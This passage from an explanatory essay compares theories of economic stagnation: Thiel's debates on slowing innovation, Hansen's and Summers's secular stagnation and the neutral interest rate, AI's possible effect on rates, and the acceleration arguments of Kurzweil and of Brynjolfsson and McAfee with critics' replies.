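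He also blamed a loss of nerve. In the essay he conceded that "the state can successfully push science", as it had with the atomic bomb and the moon landings, but he knew of no American politician who would cut health spending to pay for biotechnology research. He wrote that a letter from Einstein would now get lost in the White House mail room. This comparison overstates how responsive the government was in 1939. An intermediary delivered Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in person, and the government was slow to act on it.

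Failure then discourages new attempts. Thiel told Cowen that no sensible parent would encourage a child to study nuclear engineering, whereas success in software kept attracting people to the field. This would explain how a slowdown could outlast its original cause.

Gordon, by contrast, argues that the jump from the horse to the jet could happen only once, and that airliners stopped getting faster because speed burns fuel. Thiel saw the cost of fuel as a further failure, because no one had found cheaper energy. In the 2013 opening statement that Vator published, he denied that slowdowns were natural, called this one "a cultural decision", and said this made him the optimist. If rules and attitudes caused the slowdown, changing them could end it, but no law could repeat gains that Gordon thinks were possible only once.

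The contrast between atoms and bits fits Thiel's explanation, since computing, the lightly regulated industry, did best. It also fits a simpler explanation, that engineers could keep shrinking transistors for decades but could not improve aeroplanes in a similar way. If computing slowed after 2000, as Thiel claimed, regulation can't fully explain the slowdown, because he considered computing nearly free of it. Thiel allowed for more than one cause. He called the slowdown "overdetermined", and in the essay he listed the complexity of human biology among possible reasons for the shortage of new drugs.

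Thiel's remedies changed more than his diagnosis. In *The Pessimistic Billionaire*, a 2012 Newsweek column, the historian Niall Ferguson found him surprisingly confident, for a libertarian, that government could promote technology. Talking to Cowen, Thiel was doubtful about government and hoped a few conspicuous successes by private companies would encourage others. His best guess was that information technology would spread into the physical world, for example through self-driving cars. He later turned to politics and hoped Donald Trump would at least start a conversation about stagnation. The Nation (2025) reported that he had come to call that hope "a preposterous fantasy".

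Thiel, who also spoke at the Singularity Summits, told Cowen that he disagreed with Kurzweil as well. He objected to any forecast in which people could "sit back, eat popcorn" and watch the future arrive. When Cowen asked which number would show that the stagnation had ended, Thiel rejected the question because the answer depended on what people did. His response is consistent with his theory but leaves no way to test it.

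### The debates with Schmidt and Andreessen

In July 2012 Thiel debated Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, at a conference in Aspen, Colorado. Schmidt credited technology and globalisation with lifting about two billion people out of poverty and expected progress to accelerate. Thiel answered that poor countries can grow by copying what already works, and only rich ones need inventions. China can therefore grow very fast while the technological frontier hardly moves.

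Schmidt attributed America's troubles to an ageing population, spending on benefits and bad government. Thiel replied that if politics and demography could outweigh technology, technology was no longer a powerful force. Schmidt answered that Thiel was himself blaming 40 years of stagnation on government policy. Both criticisms were fair, since each man explained poor results largely by politics. Helft (2012), in *Thiel vs. Schmidt*, reported that they agreed government was broken but disagreed about what was wrong with it.

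Thiel's best-known argument of the evening was about Google's cash, which he put at $30 billion to $50 billion. If technology were accelerating and interest rates were near zero, he said, Google should have had plenty of profitable ideas to spend it on. Schmidt replied that recruiting, property and regulation limited the company more than money did, and acknowledged that he agreed with Thiel about regulation. Thiel conceded that Google was a great company and that a few narrow fields had advanced a good deal. *Thiel v. Schmidt* (2012), a post on Cowen's blog, credited Thiel with the "knockout punch", while Helft thought it unclear whether anyone had won. Google's cash is weak evidence about the whole economy, because a company can run out of projects that suit its own staff and business while good ideas remain elsewhere.

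The following year he debated the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at the Milken Institute's conference in California. Thiel joked that iPhones had as much computing power as the Apollo missions, and people used them to throw angry birds at pigs. Andreessen granted that much of Twitter was about what someone's cat had for breakfast, but called it "instant public global messaging for free", which earlier generations would have thought miraculous. He argued that cheap communication could also replace some travel and help inventors in every industry work together.

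Andreessen added that people had laughed at the car and the internet too. Thiel had anticipated this, and said that people once joked about inventions because they were strange and frightening, but now joked because they were trivial. Past mockery is weak evidence for either side, since people also laugh at inventions that deserve it. Andreessen's opening case rested mostly on what communication would make possible over the next 20 or 30 years, so it didn't refute Thiel's claim that progress in energy and medicine had slowed over the previous 40. Thiel admitted that there was no "one to one mapping" between economic data and technological progress, a larger concession than he had made in his essay.

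### Objections to the slogan and the story

The economist Joshua Gans, quoted by Econlib, doubted that people wanted flying cars at all. He thought they wanted to get around faster, which flying cars could not help them do in cities. This answers Thiel's example but not his complaint, because people are not travelling faster by other means either.

Virginia Postrel, who writes about culture and technology, disputed Thiel's picture of the mid-century mood. She argued that Americans expected a better future because they could see their own lives improving, and that only a minority cared for stories about space travel. If she is right, optimism was mostly a result of progress, and reviving grand visions won't do much to restart progress.

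*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a post on a University of Washington website, describes the internet and AI as "systemic forces" that reshape whole economies, and argues that small advances can accumulate into large ones. On this view, Thiel's line between bits and atoms is misleading, since software changes how physical industries work. The post still accepts part of Thiel's diagnosis, because it also blames badly aligned institutions and incentives. In *Peter Thiel and Andy Kessler on the state of technology and innovation* (2013), the financial writer Andy Kessler expected another burst of breakthroughs soon, on the grounds that innovation comes in waves. Both arguments are compatible with slow productivity growth up to that point.

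### The investor's interest

Gibney disclosed that about 20 percent of the capital Founders Fund managed belonged to its own partners and employees, compared with an industry norm of 1 percent. That suggests they believed what they wrote, but it also gave them a reason to persuade others that most venture capitalists were wasting money on trifles. The manifesto's examples of ambitious companies include SpaceX, Facebook and Palantir, and Thiel had invested in all three. In a thread about the manifesto on the technology forum Hacker News (clay, 2011), one commenter complained that Thiel had himself funded the trivial internet companies he deplored.

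Ferguson thought Silicon Valley investors were usually biased toward praising technology, because it has made most of them rich. But a venture capitalist can also profit from pessimism about technology in general if it makes his own companies look exceptional.

The manifesto's financial argument is also weaker than its rhetoric. Gibney reported that venture capital's average and median returns had been negative since 1999, and blamed the move away from difficult technology. But most strategies would look bad measured from 1999, near the top of the internet bubble, and he admitted that the worthless companies of the late 1990s had produced the best returns in the industry's history. He also wrote that the firm had "no direct evidence" that it should be funding hard technical problems. RealClearBooks' *Are Flying Cars Finally Here?* (2024) judged the document underwhelming as an investment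 thesis, and noted that readers had treated it as "something of a spiritual treatise".

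## Secular stagnation: the shortage-of-demand thesis

Secular (long-term) stagnation is the claim that desired saving chronically exceeds desired investment, so that spending falls short of what the economy can produce. Such a shortage of demand leaves workers and factories idle, however good the technology is. People often confuse secular stagnation with the great stagnation, in which slow innovation limits what the economy can produce.

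### Hansen in 1938

Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist, set out the idea in his December 1938 presidential address to the American Economic Association, when the United States had still not recovered from the Great Depression. In the printed version, *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*, Hansen (1939) described secular stagnation as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and depressions that leave a hard core of unemployment.

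Hansen reasoned that people save part of their incomes, so an economy reaches full employment only if investment makes up the missing spending. Population growth, new territory and inventions had given businesses reasons to invest. By his rough estimate, population growth alone accounted for about 60 percent of American capital formation in the late nineteenth century, since more people needed more houses and public utilities. But the US population, which had grown by 16 million in the 1920s, was growing only half as fast in the 1930s, and no important areas were left to settle. Inventions were the only remaining reason to invest, and Hansen thought none on the scale of the railway or the car had appeared that decade.

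Cowen's list of low-hanging fruit also includes land and inventions, but he valued them for the output they added, while Hansen valued them because they gave people something to invest their savings in. Hansen would therefore worry about an invention that let firms produce more with less equipment, even though Cowen would welcome it.

*Secular Stagnation* (Gordon, 2015) points out that underlying productivity growth in the late 1930s was as fast as at any time in American history. The Depression therefore combined a severe shortage of demand with rapid innovation. War spending, the baby boom and the building of the suburbs then ended the shortage, and economists lost interest in the theory of secular stagnation. Backhouse and Boianovsky's *Secular stagnation* found that use of the term in academic journals declined after 1950.

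### Summers and the lower limit on interest rates

Lawrence Summers, another Harvard economist and a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea on 8 November 2013 in a speech at the *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer* (2013). He was puzzled that reckless lending and inflated house prices had not overheated the economy before the 2008 financial crisis. Inflation was subdued and unemployment was not unusually low. He was also puzzled by the weak recovery. Output should have caught up after the panic ended in 2009, as it would after a long power cut, but four years later the share of adults in work had not risen at all.

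Summers suggested that the real short-term interest rate needed for full employment might have fallen to −2 or −3 percent in the mid-2000s, which could explain both puzzles. He added that this "may all be madness".

Economists call that rate the neutral or natural rate of interest, written $r^*$. It is the real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation) at which the economy has full employment and stable inflation. If people want to save more than businesses want to invest, interest rates normally fall, which discourages saving and makes borrowing cheaper until saving and investment match. A central bank helps by cutting its own rate, but it can't cut far below zero because savers would switch to cash.

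The real rate $r$ equals the nominal rate $i$ minus expected inflation $\pi^e$. If $i$ can't fall below zero, the lowest possible real rate is $-\pi^e$, and the economy has a lasting problem when

$$r^* < -\pi^e$$

With expected inflation of 2 percent, the central bank can match a neutral real rate of −1 percent by setting its nominal rate at 1 percent. If the neutral rate is −3 percent, the bank would need a nominal rate of −1 percent. If it stops at zero, the real rate is −2 percent, one percentage point too high.

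If the interest rate can't fall far enough to match saving with investment, output has to fall instead. Suppose an economy without government or trade could produce 100 units a year, but at the lowest available interest rate people want to save 20 units and firms want to invest only 17. Three units go unsold, so firms cut production and incomes fall. If investment stays at 17 and people reduce their saving by 0.3 units for each unit of lost income, output has to fall by 10 units before saving matches investment. The economy can then stay at 90 indefinitely, because firms sell everything they produce.

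In *Demand Side Secular Stagnation*, Summers (2015) argues that falling wages and prices are likely to make the shortage of demand worse. If people expect prices to fall, the real interest rate rises. Deflation also makes debts harder to repay and transfers wealth from debtors, who tend to spend it, to creditors, who tend to save it.

Summers listed many causes of the fall in the neutral rate. Rising inequality put more income in the hands of people who save a lot, and developing countries were building up reserves. Slower population growth and cheaper equipment reduced the need for investment. A Silicon Valley start-up that would have needed $5 million to $10 million fifteen years earlier now needed $500,000 to $1 million. He also mentioned the "excess cash" of Apple and Google. Thiel had cited Google's cash as evidence that the company lacked ideas, but a company would also pile up cash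 if its ideas were cheap to carry out.

In *Secular Stagnation* (2015), the economic historian Barry Eichengreen compared four explanations of secular stagnation and found that the historical evidence best supported the falling relative price of investment goods. If he is right, technological progress helped cause the shortage of demand, because firms could buy the same equipment for less money.

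A common objection is that useful investments can't run out. Paul Samuelson asked why people wouldn't flatten hills at a zero interest rate, since even a tiny permanent saving in transport would eventually repay the cost. Summers replied that whoever paid for the work might not collect the benefits. He also noted that real interest rates were mostly negative in the 1970s. They caused no such trouble then because high inflation kept nominal rates well above zero.

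### The two theses compared

The table gives each thesis in its pure form, before either problem has had time to cause the other.

| | Great stagnation | Secular stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Innovation slows | Desired saving exceeds desired investment, even at the lowest available interest rate |
| Potential output | Grows more slowly | Does not change at first |
| Actual output | Stays close to potential | Stays below potential for years |
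| Unemployment | No lasting rise | Persistently high |
| Inflation | No tendency to fall, and a rise if policymakers overestimate potential output | Low or falling |
| Real interest rate | Low, because fewer investments are worth making | Low, but still too high for full employment |
| Remedy | Better research and fewer obstacles to new technology | Public investment and other ways to raise spending |

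Acting on the wrong diagnosis can do harm. A government that borrows and spends to raise demand will mostly raise prices if the problem is slow innovation. Deregulation, Thiel's preferred remedy, may do little if the problem is weak demand. Summers warned that raising supply without raising demand would push prices down and real interest rates up.

### Why low interest rates can't settle it

Both theses predict low real interest rates. When innovation slows, firms have fewer profitable projects to borrow for, and households that expect smaller pay rises save more for the future. In the simplest textbook model,

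$$r^* = \rho + \theta g$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, $\rho$ measures people's impatience and $\theta$ their dislike of uneven consumption over time. If $\theta$ is 1, a one-point fall in growth lowers the neutral rate by one point. The great stagnation alone could therefore explain part of the fall in interest rates without any shortage of demand.

Inflation is better evidence of whether demand or supply has weakened. Summers applied the test economists use for a single market. When quantity falls, demand has probably weakened if the price falls too, and supply has probably weakened if the price rises. After 2008 output was disappointing and inflation fell. In the year to January 2015, the inflation rate that US bond prices implied for the next five years dropped from 2.0 to 1.5 percent. This supports Summers, although oil prices fell sharply in the same months,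 which lowered inflation for reasons other than weak American demand.

The other useful measure is the output gap, the difference between actual and potential output. Gordon thought it was already small in early 2015. Output had grown by 2.4 percent a year over the previous five years while unemployment fell from 10 to 6 percent. If potential output had been growing by 3 percent a year, unemployment should have risen. Gordon concluded that potential growth must have been well below 2.4 percent.

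Summers replied that the gap had narrowed only because forecasters had lowered their estimates of potential output. Returning to the path they had expected in 2007 would take more than five years of 4 percent growth. The two men disagreed partly about people who had stopped looking for work, who don't count as unemployed. Gordon treated their departure as a loss of labor supply, but weak demand could also have caused it, in which case many would return when jobs became available.

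Events over the next few years gave some support to both the demand-side explanation and Gordon's supply-side one. By late 2019 US unemployment had fallen to 3.5 percent without much inflation, which suggests that the economy had more room to grow than Gordon believed in 2015. But putting people back to work had not ended the productivity slowdown.

The slowdown of the 1970s is even harder to blame on weak demand. Productivity growth fell then while inflation was high, whereas a chronic shortage of demand should keep inflation low.

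### How each can cause the other

Gordon's 2015 paper presents a "supply-side view" of secular stagnation, which adds to the confusion over the name. He uses the term for slow growth in potential output from any cause, including fewer hours of work. He found that output growth fell from 3.01 percent a year in 1972–96 to 1.58 percent in 2004–14. Slower growth in hours accounts for 1.27 points of that fall, and slower productivity growth for only 0.16. Innovation was weak in both periods, so it doesn't explain most of the further slowing in output.

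Slow growth can create a shortage of demand because firms in a slow-growing economy need less new equipment. Suppose firms keep capital worth three times a year's output. If output grows 3 percent a year, they must add capital worth 9 percent of output each year. If it grows 1.5 percent, they need to add only 4.5 percent. Unless people save less or spend more elsewhere, total spending then falls short.

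Gordon thought this was happening. He estimated that potential output was growing about half as fast as actual output had in 1972–2004. Net investment had fallen to 1.0 percent of the capital stock, less than a third of its 1950–2007 average. Slower growth alone would not explain so large a drop if firms kept the same ratio of capital to output. But the 1.0 percent is a five-year average for a period that began during the recession, so weak demand probably explains some of the drop.

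Weak demand can also slow the growth of potential output. Firms that can't sell what they already make postpone buying new machines and have less reason to pay for research, and workers who spend years unemployed lose skills. Summers called this an inverse Say's Law, after the doctrine that supply creates its own demand: "Lack of demand creates lack of supply potential." In statistics covering a decade or more, a slowdown that began this way could look much like one that began with a shortage of inventions.

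Weak demand can explain at most part of the slowdown in productivity growth, which began while a housing boom was still propping up demand. Weak spending after 2008 could have prolonged the slowdown but couldn't have started it. In a September 2014 column in the Bangor Daily News, *Supply issues could hamper the US economy*, Summers conceded that limits on supply might now hold the economy back before a shortage of demand did, citing Gordon's work.

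### After the inflation of 2021

Summers still expected low growth, low inflation and low interest rates in March 2020, according to WABE's *Where are interest rates going?*. Inflation surged in 2021, and central banks raised interest rates sharply. By March 2023 Summers expected rates to be substantially higher in the long run than before the pandemic. Olivier Blanchard, a former IMF chief economist, was more cautious in their debate, but Bloomberg's *Summers, Blanchard Spar Over Long-Run Level of Interest Rates* (2023) reported that both men doubted rates would return to their earlier lows.

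The inflation is strong evidence that demand was not short in 2021 and 2022, but weaker evidence about 2013. Obstfeld (2023), in *Natural and Neutral Real Interest Rates*, attributed the price increases to government spending, the reopening of economies, war and a series of supply shocks. Heavy government spending is roughly what Summers had prescribed for a shortage of demand, so the fact that it raised demand doesn't prove there was no shortage before.

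But that defence makes the thesis hard to refute. In 2015 Summers excused Hansen's failed forecast on the grounds that the war and the baby boom were outside Hansen's theory. Summers could cite the pandemic in the same way. If some outside event can always end a "chronic" shortage, the theory gives little basis for predicting how long one should last.

Summers mostly took the simpler course of changing his forecast. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was "badly wrong" to put the neutral rate at 2½ percent, given the size of budget deficits and the need for climate investment. In an interview with Quartz, he put it closer to 4 percent. These are nominal rates, so with inflation at its 2 percent target, his estimate of the real neutral rate had risen from −2 or −3 percent to about 2 percent. Others think he gave up on secular stagnation too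 easily. Singh argues in *Larry Summers isn't worried about secular stagnation anymore* that the fundamental causes of low rates remain.

### AI and the neutral rate

Recent estimates are mostly lower than Summers's. In *What Next for r\*?*, Rachel (2025) used a model of saving and investment in advanced economies to estimate that the real neutral rate on safe assets fell from about 5 percent around 1970 to 0.6 percent in 2025. Slower growth and ageing populations were major causes. He considers anything from 0 to 1.2 percent plausible and stresses that even this range is uncertain. Without new forces, he expects the rate to drift slightly lower.

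Artificial intelligence could raise the neutral rate. Rachel's AI scenario assumes that TFP growth is 0.75 percentage points higher for a decade and 0.25 points higher after that, that firms with access to large amounts of data gain market power, and that labour's share of income falls. Under these assumptions, the neutral rate rises by about one percentage point over several years, because firms want more capital and households that expect to be richer save less. Rachel also notes that people might save more if AI made their futures less certain, which would push the rate down.

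Even in the AI scenario, central banks would have little room to cut interest rates in a bad recession. Adding 2 percent inflation to Rachel's central estimate gives a normal policy rate of 2.6 percent, or about 3.6 percent with the AI boost. Summers put the Federal Reserve's typical cut in a recession at around 4 percentage points. Interest rates could therefore hit zero again in a downturn, even if demand is ample in ordinary years.

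AI also affects demand before it affects productivity, because companies must build the data centres first. In slides presented at the Hoover Institution, Summers (2024) listed AI investment among the forces acting on interest rates. The slides show capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rising from $93 billion in 2020 to a forecast $210 billion in 2025. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware (2026). That spending works against the shortage of investment that Summers described a decade earlier, when he thought technology companies had too little to spend their money on.

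Some Federal Reserve officials now expect AI to keep interest rates up. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said that lasting gains in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, "at least temporarily" (American Banker, *Fed's Jefferson wary of inflationary pressure from AI*). Governor Michael Barr said in February 2026 that the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason to cut rates (Bloomberg Law, *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate*, 2026). In May, with inflation still well above target, Alberto Musalem of the St. Louis Fed warned against relying on future productivity growth to bring it down (Reuters, *Fed's Musalem says it's risky to bet that AI will ease inflation*, 2026).

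However, *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the investment firm PIMCO, finds little support in existing evidence for the popular argument that AI will raise the neutral rate. Even a higher rate would not show that innovation had recovered, because government borrowing or a boom in building data centres that never pay off can also raise it.

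## The case for acceleration: Kurzweil, Brynjolfsson and McAfee

Ray Kurzweil, who has worked as a director of engineering at Google, thinks that technological progress speeds itself up. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) make the weaker claim that digital technology is improving very quickly, that most of its effects are still to come, and that flat incomes are a sign that people are failing to keep up with it. Their claim could be true even if Kurzweil's is false, though critics often treat the three men as one camp.

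### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress accelerates because people use each generation of tools to make the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, for example, so better computers bring further improvements sooner. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. A new method then takes over, and the successive S-curves together form one exponential. As the technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which raises the growth rate itself.

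A chain of S-curves doesn't have to accelerate. Suppose each new method eventually makes computing a thousand times cheaper. If a new method arrives every 20 years, computing per dollar grows at a steady long-run rate, doubling about every two years. Progress accelerates only if the gaps between methods get shorter or the gains from each get larger.

Kurzweil's main evidence is the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. They used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001, so the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

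The computer scientist Jaron Lanier wondered whether Kurzweil had picked machines that fitted his curve. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and asked whether any calculator from 1901 could compete with a device from 2001. None could, which shows that computing improved, but not that the growth rate rose or that other technologies follow the same path.

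Most of Kurzweil's other examples, such as computer memory, data transmission and DNA sequencing, also involve handling information. Air travel, one of Gordon's examples of a gain that ended, fits poorly with a law that is supposed to cover all technology. The jet replaced the propeller, much as the transistor replaced the vacuum tube, but no faster successor has replaced the subsonic jet.

### Where the acceleration comes from

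Kurzweil's essay includes a small mathematical model. Let $V$ be computing power per dollar and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $dW/dt = c_1c_2W$, so knowledge grows at the constant rate $c_1c_2$. Better computers helping to design better computers therefore produce only steady exponential growth. To get a rising rate, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, $N$, and assumes that it grows exponentially too:

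$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V = c_1 c_2 N W$$

The growth rate of knowledge is now $c_1c_2N$, which rises as fast as spending does. Kurzweil calls the result "double exponential" growth. (The final formula in his essay contains a slip. It makes the growth rate rise in a straight line, but his assumptions do imply the double exponential.)

The model assumes that doubling computing power always doubles the new knowledge produced per year, however much people already know. If discoveries get harder as knowledge grows, doubling computing power would yield less than that, and growth would slow unless spending rose fast enough to compensate. The record of the 49 machines can't rule this out, because spending was rising throughout.

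Kurzweil also applied the idea to technology as a whole. He estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the next 25 years would bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate. He counted 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the following five years. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he describes this as four times the progress of the whole twentieth century. The 25 years have now passed, but nobody can check the forecast because he never defined a unit of progress.

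### The second machine age

Brynjolfsson and McAfee published *Race Against the Machine* in 2011 and *The Second Machine Age* in 2014. They argue that computers are multiplying mental power in the second machine age, as steam engines and their successors multiplied muscle power in the first. Even steady doubling of computing power eventually produces enormous steps, so their argument doesn't depend on the doubling time getting shorter.

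They illustrate this with a story that Kurzweil also liked to tell. The inventor of chess asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The 32nd square takes about 2.1 billion grains and brings the total to 4.3 billion, roughly the harvest of one large field. The 33rd square alone takes as much as the first half of the board. By the 64th square, the emperor owes 18 billion billion grains, which Kurzweil estimated would need rice fields covering twice the Earth's surface.

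Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings in computer performance between the Second World War and 2001. Brynjolfsson and McAfee started in 1958, assumed a doubling every 18 months, and placed the beginning of the second half of the chessboard in 2006. The date therefore depends on where the count begins, and nothing special happens at the halfway point, since every square holds twice as much as the one before. The story explains why people who have watched the early doublings underestimate the later ones. But it describes only the power of computers, which can double without doubling what people get from them, such as the number of letters they write.

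Their other reason for optimism is that inventors make new things by combining existing ones, and each invention adds a part that others can use. In his 2013 TED talk *The key to growth?*, Brynjolfsson described an app by one of his students that reached 1.3 million users. The student had built it on Facebook, which ran on the web, which ran on the internet. On this view, inventions don't use up a fixed stock of low-hanging fruit.

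They also had an answer to Cowen's figures on median income, which can stagnate while total income grows. Suppose five workers earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100, for a total of 250. If the total rises to 300 and the highest earner gets the entire gain, average income rises by 20 percent, but the median stays at 40. In a May 2011 interview on US public television, reported by Econlib (2011), Brynjolfsson blamed "skill-biased technical change", meaning technology that helps skilled workers and harms the livelihoods of less educated ones. *Race Against the Machine* added that superstars were gaining relative to everyone else, and owners of capital relative to workers.

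But an unequal division of output can't explain why output per hour itself grew slowly, so Brynjolfsson and McAfee need either another explanation for the slow growth or different productivity figures.

### Cowen and Brynjolfsson, 2011

Cowen and Brynjolfsson debated at the Techonomy conference in Tucson, Arizona, in November 2011. In his opening statement, in Worth's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Believe Tech Is Central Economic Driving Force*, Cowen repeated his book's points about median income, health care and schooling, and added that gains in computing might just about make up for the losses elsewhere. He also discussed total factor productivity and said Americans were generating new ideas at about a sixth of the rate of the 1920s and 1930s.

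Brynjolfsson replied that he saw many of the same symptoms but explained them very differently. In Worth's *Erik Brynjolfsson Argues That Tech Is Major Driver of Economic Growth*, he says that technology was advancing faster than ever and the median worker was not keeping up. But his chart showed output per person doubling about every 35 years since the 1800s, which is steady growth of 2 percent a year rather than acceleration.

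He also said that productivity had grown faster in the past decade than in the 1990s. He was right by the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures quoted earlier, which show output per hour growing by about 2.0 percent a year in 1990–2000 and 2.5 percent in 2000–2008. But all of that advantage came before 2005, and a ten-year average didn't show the slowdown that had already begun.

Cowen had tried to discount such figures in advance by calling them "productivity gains from firing". When a firm dismisses its least productive workers, output per hour rises even if the remaining workers produce no more than before. Firings can raise the figures after a recession, but not indefinitely, and they don't show that technology had stalled.

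Brynjolfsson rebutted the argument based on median income but not the one based on total factor productivity, because his figures were for output per worker and per person. Cowen never explained why slow innovation should hurt the median worker more than the rich, as a reader of Arnold Kling's Econlib post (2011) complained. Kling, an economist, thought both men might be right, though the debate left him more sympathetic to Cowen.

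### Gordon and Brynjolfsson at TED, 2013

In February 2013 Gordon and Brynjolfsson gave opposing talks at TED. In *The death of innovation, the end of growth*, Gordon again posed the choice between indoor plumbing and the last decade's inventions, and presented four of his six headwinds. Brynjolfsson described the economy's troubles as growing pains as it reorganised around computers, and pointed out that factories had needed decades to benefit from electricity.

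Gordon counted inequality as a headwind to growth, while Brynjolfsson saw it as the main harm from rapid innovation, so falling pay for typical workers was consistent with both views. Brynjolfsson said little about ageing or debt, which could slow the growth of living standards even if he was right about computers. Gordon's plumbing example concerned past inventions, so it did not answer Brynjolfsson's case, which rested on what would come next.

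When Gordon and Brynjolfsson met again on a later panel, the economist Brad DeLong suggested that they were measuring different things. His *Cato Institute Conference*, published by Equitable Growth, says that economists normally track how fast the cost of producing today's goods falls, whereas Brynjolfsson wanted to track how fast it became cheaper to be equally well off. A free online service may improve the second measure without affecting the first. Gordon and Brynjolfsson eventually agreed to test their views with a bet on future productivity growth.

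### Replies from Kelly and Mokyr

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the technology magazine Wired, had attacked Gordon's plumbing example a month before TED. In *The Post-Productive Economy*, published on The Technium, he describes large, handsomely carved farmhouses in Yunnan, China, whose owners had mobile phones and social media accounts but no running water or toilets. In Kelly's view, they had chosen phones over plumbing, the choice that Gordon's audiences laughed at.

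Gordon answered in a letter that Kelly published. He argued that phones are cheap, while a flush toilet is useless without public pipes. He added that ordinary mobile phones existed in 2002, so anyone choosing the plumbing in his thought experiment could keep one. The point about 2002 is decisive against Kelly's use of the example. The argument about price and pipes is weaker, because Kelly had already noted that these families could afford at least an outhouse, which needs no pipes, and had not built one.

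Kelly also argued that the third industrial revolution began with the commercial internet, not with the computers of 1960, and was therefore only about 20 years old. Gordon replied that networks were not new, since American city homes had acquired electricity, gas, telephone, water and sewage connections between 1870 and 1929. That comparison helps us judge the internet's relative importance, but not how long its effects will take.

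Kelly's most original claim was that productivity is the wrong measure, since nobody would want Picasso to spend fewer hours on each painting. Gordon agreed that GDP omits much of what people value, but said it always had, and that the freedom to travel by car was just as hard to measure. Kelly also expected productivity to rise eventually, perhaps over another 80 years. If a rise would confirm his view and no rise would show only that economists were measuring the wrong thing, productivity data can't count against it. Cowen, whose thesis Kelly was implicitly rejecting, called the essay "a very good piece" in *Kevin Kelly on why Robert Gordon is wrong* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

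Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, responded to the low-hanging fruit metaphor in an article for VoxEU, writing that science, helped by better instruments, builds "taller and taller ladders". He also argued that inventions create a demand for more inventions. Antibiotics led to resistant bacteria, and artificial fertiliser prevented famines but polluted water, and both problems now need solutions.

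Gordon's reply that people had often foreseen inventions concerns whether anyone can predict the future. It doesn't address the argument about ladders, which could hold whether or not inventions are predictable. Mokyr's point about new problems helps his case less than he seems to think. A new antibiotic that replaces one that no longer works is a real achievement, but it only returns patients to where they were before. Mokyr (2013), in *Technopessimism Is Bunk*, acknowledges that people may have to run just to stay in place. An economy could have many active inventors and still have slow growth in living standards.

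He was also careful not to endorse Kurzweil, writing that it was hard to say whether human minds would merge with computers. His optimism requires only that useful discoveries continue.

### Gordon's 2014 rebuttal

In June 2013 Gordon debated McAfee on The Economist's website over the motion that technological change was accelerating. Readers voted for McAfee by 71 percent to 29. Gordon wrote his 2014 paper partly in response to such audiences, and its best question was what change was supposed to be accelerating relative to. If the claim were literally true, he wrote, innovation should raise productivity growth more in 2013–23 than in 2003–13, and more in 2003–13 than in the decade before, though the second of these predictions had already proved false.

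Gordon also denied that exponential growth was unique to computing. American income per person grew about tenfold between 1891 and 2007, though at that rate it would take more than 1,100 years to reach the second half of the chessboard.

He then questioned whether buyers were still benefiting from the doublings. Adjusted for performance, the price of computing and communications equipment fell by 15 percent in 1998 but by barely 1 percent in 2012. Prices halve in a little over four years at the 1998 rate, but take almost 70 years at the 2012 rate. This slowdown would seriously weaken the chessboard argument if the official price index were accurate, but other economists have disputed its accuracy.

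Other parts of the rebuttal are less convincing. Gordon thought much of the work on "big data" was a zero-sum contest in which companies took customers from one another. That was a fair description of marketing, but not of data used in science. He also argued that as data becomes almost free, the benefit of a little more of it falls towards zero. But the whole supply of something can be very valuable even when one more unit adds little. An extra litre of tap water is worth almost nothing, for example, yet Gordon himself ranked running water among the greatest inventions.

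Gordon complained that *The Second Machine Age* skips from the steam engine to the computer, leaving out electricity and the car. He also noted that one of its examples of progress, sending a file by e-mail instead of handing over a disk, dated from about 1993. Both criticisms of the book are reasonable, but they don't settle what computers will do in future, and he offered no direct argument against recombination.

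### Do more combinations mean more inventions?

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. With 100 parts there are 4,950 possible pairs, and with 1,000 parts there are 499,500. If combinations were all that inventors needed, a tenfold increase in parts would bring a hundredfold increase in inventions.

But someone has to find out which combinations work. Let $C$ be the number of untried combinations, $R$ the yearly budget for testing them, $c$ the cost of one test, and $p$ the share that turn out to be useful. Then

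$$\text{useful inventions per year} = p \times \min\left(C,\ \frac{R}{c}\right)$$

Suppose inventors can afford 5,000 tests a year and one combination in a thousand is useful. With 100 parts, they can try every pair within a year and find about five inventions. With 1,000 parts, they have enough pairs to test for a century, but they still find about five inventions a year. If each test costs twice as much because the parts are more complicated, they find only two or three a year.

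Recombination is therefore a good answer to the fear that inventions will run out. But it doesn't show that they will come faster, because faster invention requires cheaper tests, a bigger budget or a better way of guessing which combinations will work. The economist Martin Weitzman, whose 1998 model of "recombinant growth" is the usual source of the idea, also thought that the limit to growth might lie in processing new ideas rather than in having them.

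In his VoxEU article, Mokyr gives one reason to think that sorting is getting easier. He says that search tools have improved faster than scientists can produce new knowledge. A chemist can now check in seconds whether anybody has already tried a compound. That avoids repeating tests, but chemists must still run the experiments that nobody has done. Mokyr also worried about who would separate sound findings from nonsense as information grew.

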